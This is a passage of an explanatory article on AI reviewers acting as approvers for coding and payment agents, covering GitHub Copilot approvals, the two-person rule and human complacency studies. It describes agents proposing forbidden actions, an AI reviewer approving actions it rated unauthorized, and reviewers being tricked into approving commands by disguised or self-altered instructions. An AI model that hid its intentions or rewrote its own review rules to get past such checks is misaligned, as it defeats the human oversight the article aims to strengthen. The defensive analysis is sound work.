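| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The high miss rates therefore came more from vague instructions than from poor judgment. Stronger reviewer models did not consistently help. When the agents themselves received the limits, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the added limits were complete, so a real company would probably see a smaller improvement. It can still benefit from writing down which suppliers, accounts and amounts its agent may pay.

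A second AI system adds little protection when both systems lack the same fact. A human colleague might know, for example, who owns a set of files, even when nobody has written it down.

Clear rules did not prevent every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized and medium risk, yet approved 16 of them, usually because they seemed small or reversible. A payment gate should refuse an unauthorized payment even if the amount is small.

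### Copilot as one of the approvers

In September 2026 GitHub began allowing its AI reviewer, Copilot, to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Administrators have to turn this feature on. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the change looks ready to approve, but that assessment has no effect on its own.

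Copilot's approval feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organization or a project, and can choose which files Copilot may approve. Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds new code to the change.

On a project that requires one approval, Copilot's is enough, so a change can reach the main code without anyone other than its author agreeing to it. GitHub advises users to get a human review as well as Copilot's feedback, but a project that relies on Copilot's approval doesn't enforce that advice. Administrators can require human review for sensitive files with the rule described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026). For example, they can require two reviews from the security team for any change to login code.

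The same product may even write a change and approve it. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full reviews to changes written by Copilot's coding agent. GitHub does not let the person who requested such a change approve it, a rule meant to bring in another reviewer. But its description of Copilot approvals lists no exception for Copilot's own work, so the other reviewer could be Copilot. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, blocks Claude from approving its own pull requests.

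Copilot does not review some file types, including lists of the outside software a project depends on. It also reads its review instructions from the version of the project that contains the proposed change, so a change can alter the instructions for its own review. Administrators should require human approval for changes to those instructions and to the file types Copilot skips.

An AI reviewer's approval can also mean only that it found nothing it was confident enough to report. OpenAI accepted that its code reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many.

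### Is it still a two-person rule?

The case for giving an AI reviewer a vote is that it doesn't get tired or impatient. Auto mode outperformed Anthropic's paid testers, even in long sessions. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, language models with a trusted display refused nearly all the harmful requests. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate reviewer has only one job, whereas the agent is trying to finish its task and may treat an approval gate as an obstacle.

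How much an AI reviewer helps depends on the people it works with. The table shows how often a harmful request would pass if every listed reviewer had to approve it. It uses the 89% catch rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode. The figure for one inattentive person and the AI comes directly from Anthropic's results, and the other figures assume that reviewers judge independently.

| Who must agree | Harmful requests passed, if each person catches 13.6% | If each person catches 90% |
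|---|---|---|
| Two people | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| One person and the AI reviewer | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Two people and the AI reviewer | 9.0% | 0.1% |

Replacing one of two inattentive people with the AI would prevent most of the mistakes they now let through. Two careful people would gain nothing from that swap, but adding the AI as a third reviewer would cut the mistakes they miss by about 90%. These figures apply to obviously dangerous commands, and an AI reviewer would do much worse on vague requests like those in Yang and colleagues' tests.

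The two-person rule also exists to stop one dishonest person from acting alone, and an AI reviewer is a weaker replacement for that purpose. Claude Code's auto mode mainly checks whether an action matches what the user asked for. If a dishonest manager explicitly asks the agent to pay a false supplier, the payment matches the request. A second manager would ask whether the company owes the money. An AI reviewer could check that too if it had the contract and delivery records, but the first manager must not be able to change its rules. In Claude Code, a developer's personal exceptions can override some of the company's blocks, though not its hard denies or fixed deny rules.

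AI reviewers can also be fooled. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they say the reviewer does not guarantee security. They warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. People can be fooled this way too, but a trick that works on one person won't necessarily work on a second, while it might work on every copy of the same AI reviewer.

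Finally, a company can't discipline an AI reviewer or hold it liable for a bad approval. People remain responsible, as Kunsman recognizes: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." If an AI reviewer has a vote, the company should at least name the person accountable for its settings.

One person and an AI reviewer don't satisfy a two-person rule, because that person can still cause the action without another person's agreement. A company can get most of the benefit of AI review by letting the AI refuse requests while still requiring two people to approve them.

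Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice makes most sense when these reviews are rare enough for people to take their time. Users can keep auto mode on and write "ask" rules that always trigger a prompt for particular commands, but the prompt goes to the agent's user, not to a second approver.

### People who check after a machine

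People may check less carefully when a machine has already checked the same thing. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Twenty-two worked alone. The researchers told the other 20 that a robot had already inspected the boards and showed them its marks, which the researchers had actually placed themselves. They marked every fault correctly in the first 240 images, then left 5 of the 24 faults unmarked in the last 80.

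The students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five faults, compared with 4.23 for those who worked alone, so they missed more than twice as many (34% versus 15%).

The two groups spent about the same amount of time on each image, examined about as much of it and said they had tried equally hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners were looking without fully taking in what they saw. If that's right, a company can't use the time an approver spends on a request to tell whether a machine's earlier approval has made them less attentive.

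The robot still improved the overall result. Students working alone found about 80% of the faults, while the robot and its partner together would have found about 98%, assuming the partner left the correct marks in place. The study was small, and its main result rests on five faults. Onnasch said in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) that motivation tends to drop much more in longer, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek said that testing this would require studies of skilled workers in real workplaces.

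The experiment most closely resembles a case where a manager reviews a request that an AI reviewer has already approved. On GitHub, a human reviewer who opens a change after Copilot has reviewed it can see Copilot's assessment before forming their own. Hiding the AI's verdict until the person has answered would keep it from influencing them, and hiding the first approver's verdict would do the same when both approvers are human.

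A filter has a different effect, because people see only what the AI reviewer stops. Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.4% of the others. The manager would receive about 13 requests, 9 of them harmful. Since most would be harmful, the manager would have good reason to read each one carefully. But the tenth harmful request would go through without any person seeing it.

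If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same filter would send the manager about 40 harmless requests for every harmful one. The manager might then learn that most flagged requests are harmless and start approving them by reflex.

A company can measure both problems by planting harmful requests. It can send some through the filter and others straight to the managers, as if the filter had stopped them, and count how many each one misses. It can also send managers a random sample of the requests that the filter allowed, without saying which ones they are, so that they have some chance of noticing a kind of fraud that the AI reviewer consistently misses.
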